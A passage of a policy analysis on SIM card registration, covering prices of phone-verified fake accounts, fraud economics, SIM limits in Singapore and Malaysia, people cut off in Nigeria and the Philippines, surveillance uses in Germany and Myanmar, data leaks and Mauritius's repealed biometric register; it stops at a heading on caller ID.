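The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices that such vendors charge. Its researchers published an analysis in *Science* in December 2025, covering prices from July 2024 to July 2025. They identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic, according to the index's *Methodology*. A script collects the listed price and the number of verifications in stock for each combination of country and platform. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to those with more stock. It uses data from four vendors at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

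The table gives the university's average prices for one verification and adds whether each country requires SIM registration.

| Country | Average price | SIM registration required? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Yes, for cards that carry voice calls |
| Australia | $3.24 | Yes |
| United States | $0.26 | No |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | No |
| Russia | $0.08 | Yes |

Japan and Australia were among the most expensive countries, while Indonesia, Russia and the United Kingdom were among the cheapest, at ten cents or less, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. They argue that SIM regulation could discourage online manipulation by making it more expensive.

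That is plausible, but the prices don't show that registration by itself raises them much. Russia and Indonesia both require it, and their numbers cost less than American ones, which need no registration. Japan has both strict checks and expensive SIM cards, so we can't tell from its price how much each contributes. Türkiye supports the researchers' explanation better. SIM cards are cheap there, but verifications are still relatively expensive, and registration is complicated and links each number to a passport. Demanding checks may well raise the price even if weak ones don't.

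Platforms also affect the price. Reuters found that verifying an account with an American number cost about $3 on WhatsApp and 8 cents on X. Both prices are for American numbers, so SIM registration rules can't explain the nearly 40-fold difference. The Cambridge researcher Jon Roozenbeek thought WhatsApp might vet its users more strictly. WhatsApp says it also looks at technical and behavioural signals.

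A fake account's country matters only when other users can see it. In the 30 days before national elections, the researchers found, prices rose an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, where the phone number shows which country an account comes from. They found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can post about an American election from an account registered with a Russian number. So a strict SIM rule in one country would raise the cost of impersonating a local on WhatsApp but do little about fake Facebook accounts aimed at the same people.

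The index has other limits. It records vendors' asking prices, but not how many accounts they sell or what the buyers do with them. One vendor told Reuters that it was a legal business whose customers included testers and people protecting their personal data. Verification can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another, mostly because some vendors use virtual numbers that platforms have learned to block. Governments that run influence operations often have their own equipment, so their costs don't appear in the index.

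### Which abuse a higher price would stop

Raising the price of false accounts stops an abuse once an account costs more than it earns. Fake engagement earns very little. Research from 2022, cited on the index's methodology page, found that €10 bought 10,000 likes, or about a tenth of a cent each. Fraud can earn much more. The 3,200 known victims in the SIMCARTEL case lost about €4.9 million, or roughly €1,500 each.

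The next table compares these revenues with the British and Japanese prices. The only cost it includes is verification, and the number of likes and the share of accounts that find a victim are invented.

| Use of the account | Revenue per account | Profit at $0.10 | Profit at $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling 500 likes | $0.50 | $0.40 | −$4.43 |
| Fraud with one victim per 100 accounts | $18.00 | $17.90 | $13.07 |
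| Fraud with one victim per 1,000 accounts | $1.80 | $1.70 | −$3.13 |

Japanese prices would end the trade in likes, unless the seller could use numbers from a cheaper country. The first fraudster would lose about a quarter of his profit and carry on. The second would have to give up or choose his targets more carefully. Economists would usually expect registration to stop low-profit abuse and barely affect high-profit fraud, and that seems right if profit is measured per account rather than per victim. A fraud that takes $1,800 from each victim can still make little per account if it needs thousands of accounts to find one victim.

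This may have been true of much of the SIMCARTEL business. The known losses, which are from Latvia and Austria alone, come to about ten euro cents for each of the 50 million accounts, or one victim for every 15,600 accounts. If those were all the losses, a price of $5 would have put the service out of business. But it had customers worldwide, and many accounts may have been used for spam or fake engagement, without a victim in the usual sense.

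The price of a registered SIM card looks almost irrelevant to telephone fraudsters. In Singapore, scams and other cybercrimes involved 23,519 local mobile lines in 2023 and cost victims S$384 million, according to Magzter's *TOUGHER LAWS PROPOSED TO CURB CRIMINAL MISUSE OF SIM CARDS*. That is about S$16,300 per line, more than 800 times S$20, the top of the usual range paid to recruits. In Mumbai, a network allegedly used 2,898 SIM cards and ten bank accounts to move about 240 million rupees, according to Mid-Day's *Mumbai cyber fraud racket* (2026). That is roughly 83,000 rupees per card, while the Delhi agent allegedly charged 500 to 600 rupees. Both figures somewhat exaggerate the return on a card, because police records are less likely to include lines on which nobody was defrauded. Fraudsters also have to pay callers and money launderers, but doubling the price of a card would still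 hardly deter them.

A registration rule also adds a cost per SIM card, not per account, and one card can verify many accounts. Suppose stricter checks add $5 to the price of each card. An honest customer who buys one card pays the full $5, while a vendor who uses a card to verify 100 accounts pays an extra five cents per account. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) analysed this problem using Google account prices from 2013 and 2014. An account verified with its own purchased code then cost at least 14.6 cents. If five accounts shared a SIM card, each cost between 3.4 and 9 cents, depending on the price of the card. Anyone who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

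In Maleki and colleagues' model, limiting how many accounts each number can verify works better than making numbers more expensive. At the higher card price, a limit of three accounts removes the savings from sharing and doesn't affect someone with a single account. It would inconvenience families or small businesses that share a phone, which the model leaves out. The prices are also old, and five accounts per card was a cautious assumption. But the same reasoning applies to any registered identity that its holder can reuse cheaply, and the website that accepts the identity may be better placed to limit its reuse than the government that issued it.

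### Limits on SIM cards and penalties for sellers

Singapore has tightened its limits several times. In 2014 it cut the number of prepaid cards one person could register from ten to three, according to MDDI. It didn't limit postpaid cards until April 2024, when it capped them at ten per operator. The recruits police arrested in 2026 were selling postpaid cards. Syndicates may have switched to postpaid cards because they were easier to get, which would be displacement within the phone network.

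Since February 28, 2026, the limit has been ten postpaid cards across all operators. Police reports of how many cards each recruit handed over give some idea of its effect. The range was 30 to 69 in a January report (Singapore Police Force, 2026), 30 to 83 in March (Singapore Police Force, 2026) and 30 to 64 in May (Batam News Asia, 2026). By August it had fallen to between 10 and 33. Some of these numbers exceed the new limit, perhaps because the recruits registered the cards before it took effect.

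The fall suggests that the limit is reducing the number of cards each recruit supplies. A syndicate that wants 1,000 cards needs about 12 people if each supplies 83, but 100 people if each supplies ten, and every additional recruit could talk to the police. However, the payment per card has barely changed. According to the Singapore Police Force (2026), it was S$10 to S$20 in March, May and August, although some recruits in a July case were offered up to S$30. If cards had become much scarcer while demand stayed the same, syndicates would probably have had to pay more. They may have found enough new recruits, or switched to foreign cards.

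Limiting how many SIM cards a person can register with each operator is much weaker than limiting the total across all operators. *MCMC Tightens the Prepaid Net in Malaysia's War on Scams*, in The Malketeer, reports that Malaysia now allows citizens five prepaid cards per operator and foreigners two. The country has 12 licensed operators, so a citizen could legally hold 60 cards. A limit across all operators takes more work, because they must share records or query a common database, but it leaves people who register cards for others with far fewer to sell.

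Penalties for registrants have also become harsher. Singapore's police used to struggle to prosecute people who gave away their cards, because the registrants typically claimed not to know what the cards were for. Since the law changed, anyone who knowingly supplies a card for crime in return for gain can face three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000, or both. The authorities can also bar people involved from taking out new mobile lines, according to The Star's *Seven arrested, 65 others being probed for allegedly registering SIM cards* (2026). Someone who sells ten cards at S$20 each makes S$200, which isn't worth the risk if he expects to be caught. Syndicates could still find recruits in 2026, which suggests that many recruits didn't expect to be caught or didn't know the law.

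The clearest evidence that closing a cheap source raises prices comes from Google accounts. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 of them over ten months and found that sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. Market prices for accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent during this heavy use, then recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that abusers used most. The timing is consistent with Google having caused the recovery but doesn't prove it. A recent Russian law that banned registering accounts for third parties may have had a similar effect on supply. By September 2025, the vendors in the Cambridge index had stopped offering Russian numbers, though vendors operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

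Governments can also penalise the operators, which have more to lose than a recruit or a roadside seller. In 2015 Nigeria's regulator fined MTN about $5.2 billion for failing to disconnect some five million improperly registered SIM cards, and MTN settled the following year for less than a third of that. The original fine came to about $1,000 per card, far more than an operator could expect to earn from a typical prepaid customer. A penalty of that size gives an operator a strong reason to supervise its sellers, but also a reason to disconnect anyone whose record looks doubtful, including honest customers who lack the right papers.

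## Who lost phone service because of SIM registration?

SIM registration mostly cut off people who had no accepted identity document or who couldn't easily get to a place to register. Nobody knows how many people it cut off. Operators in Nigeria and the Philippines together restricted or disconnected more than 80 million lines, but many people have several lines, and some lines have no regular user. Most of the lines in the Philippines were probably spare, while a large share of those in Nigeria were in regular use.

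### Why people fail to register

The most obvious obstacle to registering a SIM is having no identity document. The UN refugee agency's *Enhancing Livelihoods through the Power of Mobile* (2019) cites a World Bank estimate that one billion people had no legally recognised identification, about half of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. The Bank's estimate for 2021 was about 850 million. Some of these people are children or share a family phone, so neither figure measures how many people registration has cut off. Getting an identity document can also require another document. Privacy International's *101: SIM Card Registration* mentions people who can't register because they have no birth certificate.

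Distance can stop people from getting a document they are entitled to. *Nigeria blocks 73 million mobile phones in security clampdown* (Iruoma and Nwafor, 2022) reports that Charity Elem, who sells street food in a village in southeastern Nigeria, couldn't afford to travel to the registration centre about 60 kilometres away. After her line was barred, she could no longer call customers in the city to ask for orders. Nigeria had nearly 800 centres, or roughly one for every 250,000 people.

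Customers who reach a centre can still fail the check. Live checks against a government database reject honest customers whose records contain mistakes. For example, an operator might have a woman's maiden name while the database has her married name. Fingerprint readers can fail to read prints worn down by age or manual work.

Nigerian figures suggest that many people got stuck at this stage. MTN had restricted calls for 19 million customers. By the end of June 2022, about 10 million of them had submitted an identity number, but only 2.6 million could make calls again, according to MTN Nigeria's *Unaudited results for the half-year ended 30 June 2022* (2022). Airtel restricted 13.6 million customers. A year later, 6.4 million had submitted a number and 3.5 million had passed verification, according to Airtel Africa's *Results for the year ended 31 March 2023* (2023). Neither company explains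 the gap. A backlog could account for much of MTN's, since its customers had had less than three months to submit their numbers and have them verified. A backlog is a less convincing explanation for the 2.9 million Airtel customers who had submitted a number but not passed verification, unless many of them had submitted it only recently.

Other people had the documents but missed the deadline, sometimes deliberately. A Nigerian journalist told Iruoma and Nwafor that she had heard no reasonable explanation for the rule, so she switched to WhatsApp. A call centre agent didn't trust the identity agency or the phone companies with his data, because fraudsters who already had his bank verification number kept calling him.

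### Lines and people in Nigeria

The Nigerian government extended its deadline for linking SIM cards to national identity numbers nine times (African Business, *Nigeria's mass SIM cancellation hurts small businesses*, 2022) before ordering operators to bar outgoing calls from unlinked lines on April 4, 2022. Many news reports said the order affected 73 million lines, more than a third of the country's total.

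The Whistler's *FG directs telcos to bar outgoing calls on 73.1 million unlinked SIMs* (2022) got that number by subtracting the 125 million lines for which customers had submitted an identity number from the 198.1 million lines that existed in February. MTN and Airtel reported restricting 32.6 million lines between them. The other operators would have had to restrict about 40 million more to reach 73 million, so the real total may well have been lower.

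The number of people who lost a line was lower still. *NIN-SIM Linkage* (2022), the Nigerian Communications Commission's announcement of the order, reported that 78 million identity numbers had been issued by then. With 125 million lines submitted for linking, that is at least 1.6 lines per person. At the same ratio, the 32.6 million lines at MTN and Airtel would have belonged to about 20 million people, some of whom also had a linked line that still worked.

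Most of these SIM cards were still in use, though. MTN said the 67 percent of its subscribers who had submitted a national identification number accounted for 76 percent of its 2021 service revenue, according to ITWeb Africa's *MNOs in Nigeria brace for financial impact of SIM NIN registration compliance* (2022). The remaining third brought in 24 percent, so the average unlinked subscriber spent nearly two thirds as much as the average linked one. Airtel estimated that the barring cost it about $110 million in revenue in the first year.

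The order left incoming calls and mobile data working, and MTN noticed affected customers switching to data. That helped people with a smartphone and a good connection, but only about half the phones on MTN's network were smartphones, and the network is poor in many places. Constance Chioma, a teacher, used to call her son every morning to check that he was safe at his university in the northeast, where insurgents and kidnappers operate. After the order blocked her outgoing calls, she tried WhatsApp, but her connection often wasn't good enough.

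Some people gave up on their old line and bought a new one. About 18 percent of MTN's new connections each month came from people whose calls it had restricted. They could make calls again, but customers or relatives who had only the old number would have had trouble reaching them. Airtel noticed "some SIM consolidation", according to its *Conference Call Transcript Q1’23*, which presumably means that people with several cards kept fewer of them. So the number of lines still barred overstates how many people still could not make calls.

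An earlier stage of the campaign affected people who had no line yet. Regulators restricted new SIM sales and activations, and MTN's subscriber count fell by 7.6 million in the first half of 2021, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN loses subscribers in its biggest market* (2021). Its service revenue still rose by 24 percent, so the lost subscribers probably spent little. But poor people who wanted their first phone would also have spent little, so their exclusion would barely affect MTN's revenue.

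### The Philippine deactivations

By July 30, 2023, Filipinos had registered 113,969,014 of the country's 168,016,400 SIM cards, and operators cut off the other 54 million completely, according to SunStar's *54 million unregistered sim cards deactivated* (2023). The country has only about 110 million people, including small children, so many of those cards must have been spares.

The largest operator, Globe, deactivated about 30 million cards. It said most were inactive and blamed its own past "push-selling", according to Daily Tribune's *Globe brushes off SIM listing impact*. Over 99 percent of its revenue-generating customers had registered their cards. Globe had a reason to reassure investors, but ABS-CBN News' *Almost all revenue-generating users have registered SIMs* reports that the telecommunications regulator also said almost all revenue-generating SIM cards had been registered.

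| Company | Lines affected | What customers lost | Share of business at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTN Nigeria | About 19 million | Outgoing calls | About 9% of service revenue (outgoing calls only) |
| Airtel Nigeria | 13.6 million | Outgoing calls | About 7% of revenue |
| Globe (Philippines) | About 30 million | All service | Under 1% of revenue-generating customers |

The companies measured this in slightly different ways, but that doesn't explain such a large difference between the countries. Most Filipinos who used their phones regularly had registered, but millions of regular users in Nigeria had not.

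Globe's revenue is a poor measure of the hardship deactivation caused. Someone who can afford one small top-up every few months contributes almost nothing to Globe's income but may depend on that card for emergencies. If 2 percent of the deactivated cards were somebody's only phone line, more than a million people lost service. Deactivation also locked people out of electronic wallets tied to the number. Their money remained safe, but they had to prove that they owned the old number before the operator would help transfer the money to a new one. The people SunStar interviewed in Cebu were mostly unbothered because they used Wi-Fi instead. They were city residents whom a reporter could still reach, so their experience is weak evidence about people in remote villages.

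### Refugees, migrants and women

Refugees and asylum seekers face legal barriers to SIM registration that they can't always overcome. Aaron Martin examined the rules in 20 countries in late 2018 for UNHCR's *Displaced & Disconnected* (2019), produced with the GSMA. In 16 of them, an asylum seeker (someone still waiting for a decision on refugee status) could not legally get a SIM card in their own name. Recognised refugees could register without serious difficulty in ten countries, and in seven others they could register under restrictions that some couldn't meet. Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Tanzania did not let them register at all.

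Refugees often had papers that didn't qualify for SIM registration. One government body might issue a refugee card that the telecommunications regulator didn't recognise, and some governments took a long time to issue cards at all. In Lebanon and Rwanda, refugees could register a SIM card but couldn't open a mobile money account. The study covers what the law allowed, which can differ considerably from what shops did, and several countries have since changed their rules.

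GSMA's *Connecting Refugees in Kenya* (2026) reported that 79 percent of refugee-hosting countries require government-issued identification for a SIM card. Some of those governments give refugees an ID that meets the requirement, so the figure is not the share of refugees who are shut out. Undocumented migrants are likely to be worse off, since applying for an ID could expose them to deportation.

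The evidence on women is weaker. In a 2017 survey of about 100,000 people in 97 countries, 48 percent of women and 59 percent of men had used a national identity card to apply for a SIM card or mobile service, according to slides by the GSMA's Yiannis Theodorou. The gap could mean that registration rules exclude women or that men buy the family's phones. A lack of documents probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap was only five points for financial services, and women were slightly more likely than men to have used a card to receive government financial support. In Nigeria, human rights groups told Iruoma and Nwafor that the barring especially hurt rural women, who may not have the money to reach a registration centre.

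### Did registration slow the spread of mobile phones?

Mobile penetration in Sub-Saharan Africa grew more slowly when registration became mandatory, according to the main econometric study, *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa* (2012). The economist Nicola Jentzsch used data on 32 countries from 2000 to 2010, when most governments in the region began to require registration. Her fixed-effects model compares each country with its own earlier record, so lasting differences between countries, such as size or terrain, can't produce the result. Her companion article, *Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa Depresses Growth in Mobile Telephony* (2012), says the likely reasons are that registration makes having a phone more expensive and that some people can't produce a document.

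This is better evidence than anything available on crime, but it doesn't show that registration kept people from having phones. Penetration is usually measured as subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. UNHCR notes that subscriber numbers fell in most markets after registration became mandatory, largely because operators disconnected unregistered lines. If those lines were second or third SIM cards, penetration would fall without anyone losing service. Growth also tends to slow once most people who can afford a phone have one, and some African markets were approaching that point when governments introduced registration. A household survey that asked the same people before and after the rule whether they could use a phone would settle much of the question.

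The GSMA found that most countries with low mobile penetration also have few people enrolled in identity systems, and its *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity* suggests that the two are directly related. They may be, but poverty could easily cause both.

### What governments have tried

Extending the deadline is the easiest remedy. Three days before the original Philippine deadline, Filipinos had registered just over 82 million cards, or 49 percent, according to the presidential broadcaster RTVM (2023). They registered more than 30 million others during a 90-day extension and a short grace period. Nearly 12 million of those came after July 6, in the last three and a half weeks, so many people seem to have waited until the deadline was close. Without an extension, some of them would probably have rushed to register in April. More time doesn't help people who can't get a document,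 and after nine extensions Nigeria still had tens of millions of unlinked lines.

Registering people closer to home should help those like Elem. ITWeb Africa's *Airtel Africa hits speed wobble in Nigeria* reports that Airtel opened enrolment centres with Nigeria's identity agency. Mobile teams that visit villages would bring registration even closer. The Philippine law called for assisted registration in remote areas, but the national totals don't count those registrations separately, so it is hard to judge how well it worked.

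Governments can remove the legal barrier by accepting refugee documents. Uganda lets refugees register with a refugee identity card or, while they wait for one, an official letter, according to GSMA's *Uganda*. Kenya formally accepted refugee cards for SIM registration on May 30, 2025. Neither change helps people the government hasn't documented at all, which is why GSMA's *Policy Note FDPs and Mobile Access* (2017) recommended also accepting cards issued by UNHCR.

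UNHCR and the GSMA also favour tiered requirements, under which people with little or no proof of identity get a basic service and those who pass a full check get more. Financial regulators already use tiers for small accounts. With phones, the risk of misuse depends heavily on what the basic tier allows. A number that can only receive texts is all that a vendor of fake online accounts needs. A card that can call anyone but can't receive verification codes would be safer, but honest users couldn't open a WhatsApp account with it.

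### Why registration is harder on honest people

A registration check tests whether a customer can produce acceptable identification, not whether he plans to commit a crime. A fraudster without suitable papers can pay a small sum to someone who has them, but asylum seekers in most of the countries UNHCR studied had no legal way to comply.

Many honest people have broken the rule too. Refugees in Kenya commonly used SIM cards registered with a borrowed Kenyan identity card until the government told them to stop in 2025, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Kenyan Government Tells Refugees to Stop Using SIM Cards Registered with Borrowed IDs*. Criminals use the same method, called straw registration. The practice makes the register less useful to police, because a mismatch between the registered name and the actual user may only mean that the user is a refugee.

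Borrowing an identity is also much riskier for an honest user than for a criminal. A fraudster may need a number for only a few days, but a refugee needs one that relatives can call for years, and perhaps one that holds her savings. If the person whose identity she borrowed reclaims the number, or the operator cancels it, she loses the number and any savings held on it. Stricter enforcement against borrowed identities therefore harms people like her more than it harms fraudsters, who already expect to replace their numbers.

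Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people in a country use unregistered phone lines and 10,000 of them are fraudsters. When registration becomes mandatory, nine in ten fraudsters buy a SIM card in someone else's name, while 5 percent of the honest users can't register and lose service. The rule cuts off 1,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people. It could still be worthwhile if each of those fraudsters would have stolen $10,000 and none moved to another channel, because victims would save $10 million, or about $200 for each honest person cut off. But a street vendor who can't call her customers for a year could easily lose more than $200, and the saving shrinks with every fraudster who moves to a messaging app.

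## How have states used SIM registers for surveillance?

States use SIM registers to identify the owner of a phone number and to find the numbers of people they already want to watch. German authorities make tens of thousands of these lookups a day under published rules. Myanmar's military government, which has executed opponents, can make the same lookups with few legal limits. Leaked documents show that phone data helped it pursue its opponents, but it is harder to prove how much this depended on SIM registration.

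### What a name adds to phone records

Even without a SIM register, mobile operators record which number called which, when and for how long, and which cell tower each phone used. If the SIM card is anonymous, these records show a number but not who uses it. Police may see that the phone was in a certain suburb on Tuesday night and called a lawyer the next morning. They can often work out whose phone it is, but they may have to watch an address or question the people it called.

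A SIM register lets a state identify phone owners by searching a database. Suppose 5,000 phones connect to the towers around a square during a demonstration. Identifying their owners one at a time without a register could take months, but matching the numbers against a register could produce a list of names and addresses the same afternoon. Some names would be wrong. For example, a woman who had lent her identity card to a cousin to register a SIM might appear on the list without having been there.

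Police can also search in reverse, from names to numbers. With a list of opposition party members, they can look up the members' numbers, then ask the operators where those phones have been and whom they called. Anonymous cards are a bigger obstacle to this search because the police have no number to start from. In a 2012 ruling quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that the register generally lets authorities obtain all of a person's numbers and link virtually any known call or message to a subscriber.

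### German lookups and the Breyer case

Germany has required operators to record prepaid customers' details since 2004. The operators keep the records, but police, security agencies and emergency call centres can search them through a central system run by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency. The system can return a subscriber's name, address or number within seconds. In 2025 it answered about 35.11 million requests, or about four for every ten residents, although many requests may concern the same person.

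The 2013 figure was nearly 7 million, according to *Automatisiertes Auskunftsverfahren*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The fivefold increase could reflect more online fraud, more emergency calls or more casual searching, and the agency's total doesn't separate them. The Breyer judgment cites 34.83 million for 2015, but that figure counts the data sets consulted. A single request can apparently involve several, so the 2015 figure doesn't show that use has hardly changed since then.

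Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two civil liberties campaigners, argued that Germany's compulsory SIM registration violated their right to private life. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by six votes to one, mainly because the law covered only basic details such as names, addresses, dates of birth and phone numbers. It did not require operators to store anything about calls or movements, so the majority considered the interference fairly limited. They accepted that registration speeds up investigations and didn't think the possibility of evasion made it useless. Only 15 of 34 European countries surveyed required operators to keep prepaid customers' details, and this lack of consensus gave Germany more freedom to choose its own policy.

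The majority also relied on several safeguards. Only listed authorities can use the automated system, and they need a separate legal power to request the data. They must delete anything they don't need. Operators must delete a customer's details by the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. The system logs every lookup, including who made it, and independent data protection authorities can inspect the logs.

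Judge Carlo Ranzoni, who dissented, thought the majority had underestimated how sensitive the data was. A name and a number reveal little by themselves, but they can connect a person to far more revealing call records and messages. He noted that the authorities don't need a court order, and that subscribers aren't told about a lookup, so they can't challenge it. "The retrieving authority is its own safeguard", he wrote. Searches can use incomplete names or numbers, so they may return many people whose only connection to a case is a similar name. He thought it unrealistic to expect data protection authorities to review some 35 million data sets a year.

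Ranzoni was more convincing about oversight. The majority noted that anyone who believes their rights have been infringed can complain, but people who never learn of a lookup have no reason to. The majority had a good point about the limited data, though, because German authorities need further legal powers to get call records. Vermeulen (2020), a legal researcher at Ghent University, criticised the court's selective use of EU case law but thought it had reached the right result. Ranzoni objected that misuse could go unnoticed, but he didn't cite an actual case of it. The court also judged the law as it stood in 2008, before Germany required customers to prove their identity.

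### Proven cases and warnings in Myanmar

Myanmar's SIM register began under a civilian government, which ran registration drives in 2016–17 and 2019–20, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. The second drive collected biometric data. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that officials called the use of several SIM cards undesirable and a central database necessary. In February 2021 the army seized power and took control of the government's telecommunications department.

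The best-documented harm involves Telenor, a Norwegian company that was then one of Myanmar's main operators. In 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported on leaked documents showing that, after the coup, Telenor had given the junta traffic data on 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, and that 500 of these customers were at immediate risk of arrest. Human rights researchers have linked the data to the arrest of Phyo Zeyar Thaw and Kyaw Min Yu, known as Jimmy, two pro-democracy activists whom the junta executed in 2022. Executives at Telenor and its competitor Ooredoo risked losing their companies' licences if they protested, four sources said in the Taipei Times report.

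These documents are strong evidence that the junta obtained phone data on people it wanted to arrest, but they don't show that it needed the SIM register to do so. Phyo Zeyar Thaw was a famous rapper and former member of parliament, so the police could probably have got his number from somebody who knew him. A register is more useful for finding people who aren't famous, such as a student who posts anonymously or a shopkeeper who sends money to the resistance.

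Frontier Myanmar's *Junta steps up phone, internet surveillance* reports that a police team works with MPT and Mytel, operators owned by the state and the military, to monitor phone users in real time and identify opponents of the regime. This suggests that the junta uses subscriber records for political policing, but the article doesn't show how many people the junta found that way.

Other claims are warnings. After the junta announced new checks on SIM registrations in September 2022, an unnamed IT expert predicted that they would make arrests easier and assumed that the junta had ordered software for tapping calls, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar activists say junta will use SIM card registration to target opposition*. Myo Swe, the head of the telecommunications department, replied that the checks were a normal procedure, but confirmed that officials were comparing users' details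 with the immigration database. His reply doesn't show whether this led to any arrests.

In Azerbaijan in 2009, Rovshan Nasirli said that security officials had questioned him because he voted by phone for Armenia, Azerbaijan's enemy, in the Eurovision Song Contest. Only 43 people in Azerbaijan had done so. Someone had evidently matched his number to his name, though it isn't clear whether they used a compulsory register or ordinary customer records.

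### How registers acquire new purposes

A government that can link phone numbers to people can use that link for purposes that have little to do with phone crime. IFEX describes SIM registration in Myanmar as the start of a central database of citizens, which the junta uses to identify travellers who are eligible for conscription. People re-registering a SIM card must now link it to their national registration card and a photograph of their face, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*.

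On March 5, 2026, the junta extended registration to phones. Every phone has a serial number, called an IMEI, which stays the same when the owner changes the SIM card. Phones could connect to the country's networks only if their IMEI was on a new register, and users had until March 31 to comply, according to EU SEE's *Junta implements mandatory IMEI registration to expand nationwide digital surveillance*. Officially this was a tax measure, according to Gregory (2026) in AsiaNews.

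The tax explanation is partly credible, because phones enter the register automatically when importers pay the tax on them. But users must also submit their name, national identity number, address and phone number, according to BNI's *Junta Introduces IMEI Registration System, Raising Surveillance Concerns*. The government wouldn't need all of this to check whether an importer had paid. Combined with the SIM register, this information could let the authorities keep tracking someone who switches to a SIM card registered in another person's name. There is no documented case so far of the authorities using the system against an opponent.

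Democracies have expanded their registers too, though usually in smaller steps. In 2007, Germany added the serial numbers of phones sold with a mobile contract. The authorities entitled to search its subscriber data include some whose work is far from counterterrorism, such as the financial regulator and customs officers looking for undeclared work.

Vetoes and court rulings can stop this growth. In early 2022 the Philippine Congress passed a SIM registration bill that also required people to use their real names on social media. President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed the bill because of the social media rule, and the version that became law later that year left that rule out. Mexico's Supreme Court stopped the 2021 biometric register.

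### Leaks of registration data

A register can also expose people to criminals. In 2022 a hacker using the name Bjorka offered for sale what was said to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, with phone numbers, national identity numbers and registration dates. The communications ministry and operators denied that the data had come from their systems. Officials reportedly found that about 15 to 20 percent of a sample matched genuine records, but nobody has publicly confirmed the full number or where the records came from.

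The total is nearly five records for each of Indonesia's roughly 275 million people. Many Indonesians change prepaid cards often, so the total could be genuine if it includes cards discarded years ago. It could also include duplicates or invented entries.

In 2017 Malaysia's regulator confirmed that records of 46.2 million mobile numbers had leaked, in a country of about 32 million people. The records included addresses and identity card numbers. SIM registration was compulsory, but operators would have kept the names and addresses of customers on monthly contracts anyway, so the registration law isn't responsible for the whole leak.

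A leak can also make the register less reliable, because stolen identity numbers help criminals register SIM cards in other people's names. Indonesia's new biometric checks reduce that risk but create a more sensitive database, since people can replace an identity card but not their face. A register of AI agents would raise a similar problem if it stored its users' identity documents.

### Why Mauritius withdrew its register

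Mauritius adopted a biometric SIM register and then abandoned it. According to Developing Telecoms' *SIM registration starts in Togo but is abandoned in Mauritius*, a commission of inquiry on drugs recommended registration in 2018 because cards used by tourists and foreign workers appeared to be ending up with drug traffickers. The eventual rules applied to everyone. The telecommunications regulator, ICTA (2023), required a colour photograph that operators would compare with the one on the customer's national identity card. People registering online also had to pass a liveness check, a set of facial challenges meant to confirm that a real person was present.

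By April 2024, customers in Mauritius had re-registered nearly one million of the country's roughly two million SIM cards, and a court had barred operators from disconnecting the rest, according to *Re-registration of SIM cards*. A Mauritius Times editorial, *Re-registration of SIM Cards*, repeated a rumour that even some members of the government feared a link between phone identities and facial recognition cameras, though nobody seems to have documented one.

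On December 27, 2024, the regulator announced that the 2023 regulations "have been repealed with immediate effect". ICTA's *Communique* (2024) gives no reason and doesn't mention photographs. An opposition alliance had won the general election the previous month, after leaked recordings of tapped phone calls caused a scandal. This may help explain the repeal. Developing Telecoms reports that operators also had to delete the photographs they had collected, but there seems to be no public confirmation that they all did.

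Registration returned about three months later in a milder form. ICTA's *The Telecommunication Directive 1 of 2025* (2025) applies only to SIM cards bought on or after April 1, 2025, so people with older cards don't have to register them again. Citizens must show an identity card or passport and proof of address, but there is no face check. Operators must also record the name and identity number of the salesperson, which should make it easier to trace sellers who register extra cards in their customers' names.

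The directive requires a yearly security audit by a certified auditor and lets the regulator request audit logs, but it doesn't limit how long operators can keep the data. Its forms also call for a copy of the customer's identity card or passport. Those documents carry a photograph, so operators may again be collecting photographs of customers' faces, even though the directive doesn't require them to compare the pictures with anything.

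### How well safeguards contain the risk

Supporters of registration argue that the danger comes from uncontrolled access to the register, and that the law can control that access. Governments can require a warrant for each search, log who made it, and make operators delete old records. The European court's survey offers some support for this. Most of the countries it covered typically required an order from a court or prosecutor, and none let the authorities keep their own database of subscribers. But the survey describes the law and doesn't show how often officials break it.

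German figures weakly suggest that making searches less convenient reduces their number. Authorities can also send operators written requests, which were only 3 to 5 percent as common as automated ones, according to the government's evidence in the Breyer case. The judges thought that having to write a request probably encouraged restraint. It may well do so, but authorities would send most requests through the faster system anyway.

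Logs can help expose misuse after it happens. In 2018 a Frankfurt lawyer, Seda Başay-Yıldız, received threats containing private details about her family. Police logs showed that somebody had looked up her data on a computer at a Frankfurt police station shortly before. Investigators checked the log because she had reported the threats. If whoever looked her up had used the information without alerting her, probably nobody would have checked. This was a police database, not a SIM register, but the same reasoning applies to both.

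Myanmar is the hardest case for supporters of registration. Warrants and logs protect people only while courts and regulators are independent, and a new government can quickly remove those protections and keep the data. Deleting old records helps more, because a later government can't search them, but it doesn't protect people whose SIM cards are still active. A government worried about this risk would do better not to collect photographs and fingerprints.

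## Did verified caller ID and real-name rules reduce abuse?

Caller ID probably reduced abusive phone calls in New Jersey in the late 1980s, when most callers used their own phones and couldn't easily display a false number. Later identity rules achieved less. American phone companies have had to sign calls cryptographically since 2021, but the number of robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) has hardly fallen. South Korea made people verify their names before commenting on large websites, and abusive comments seem to have declined only slightly.

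### Obscene calls in New Jersey

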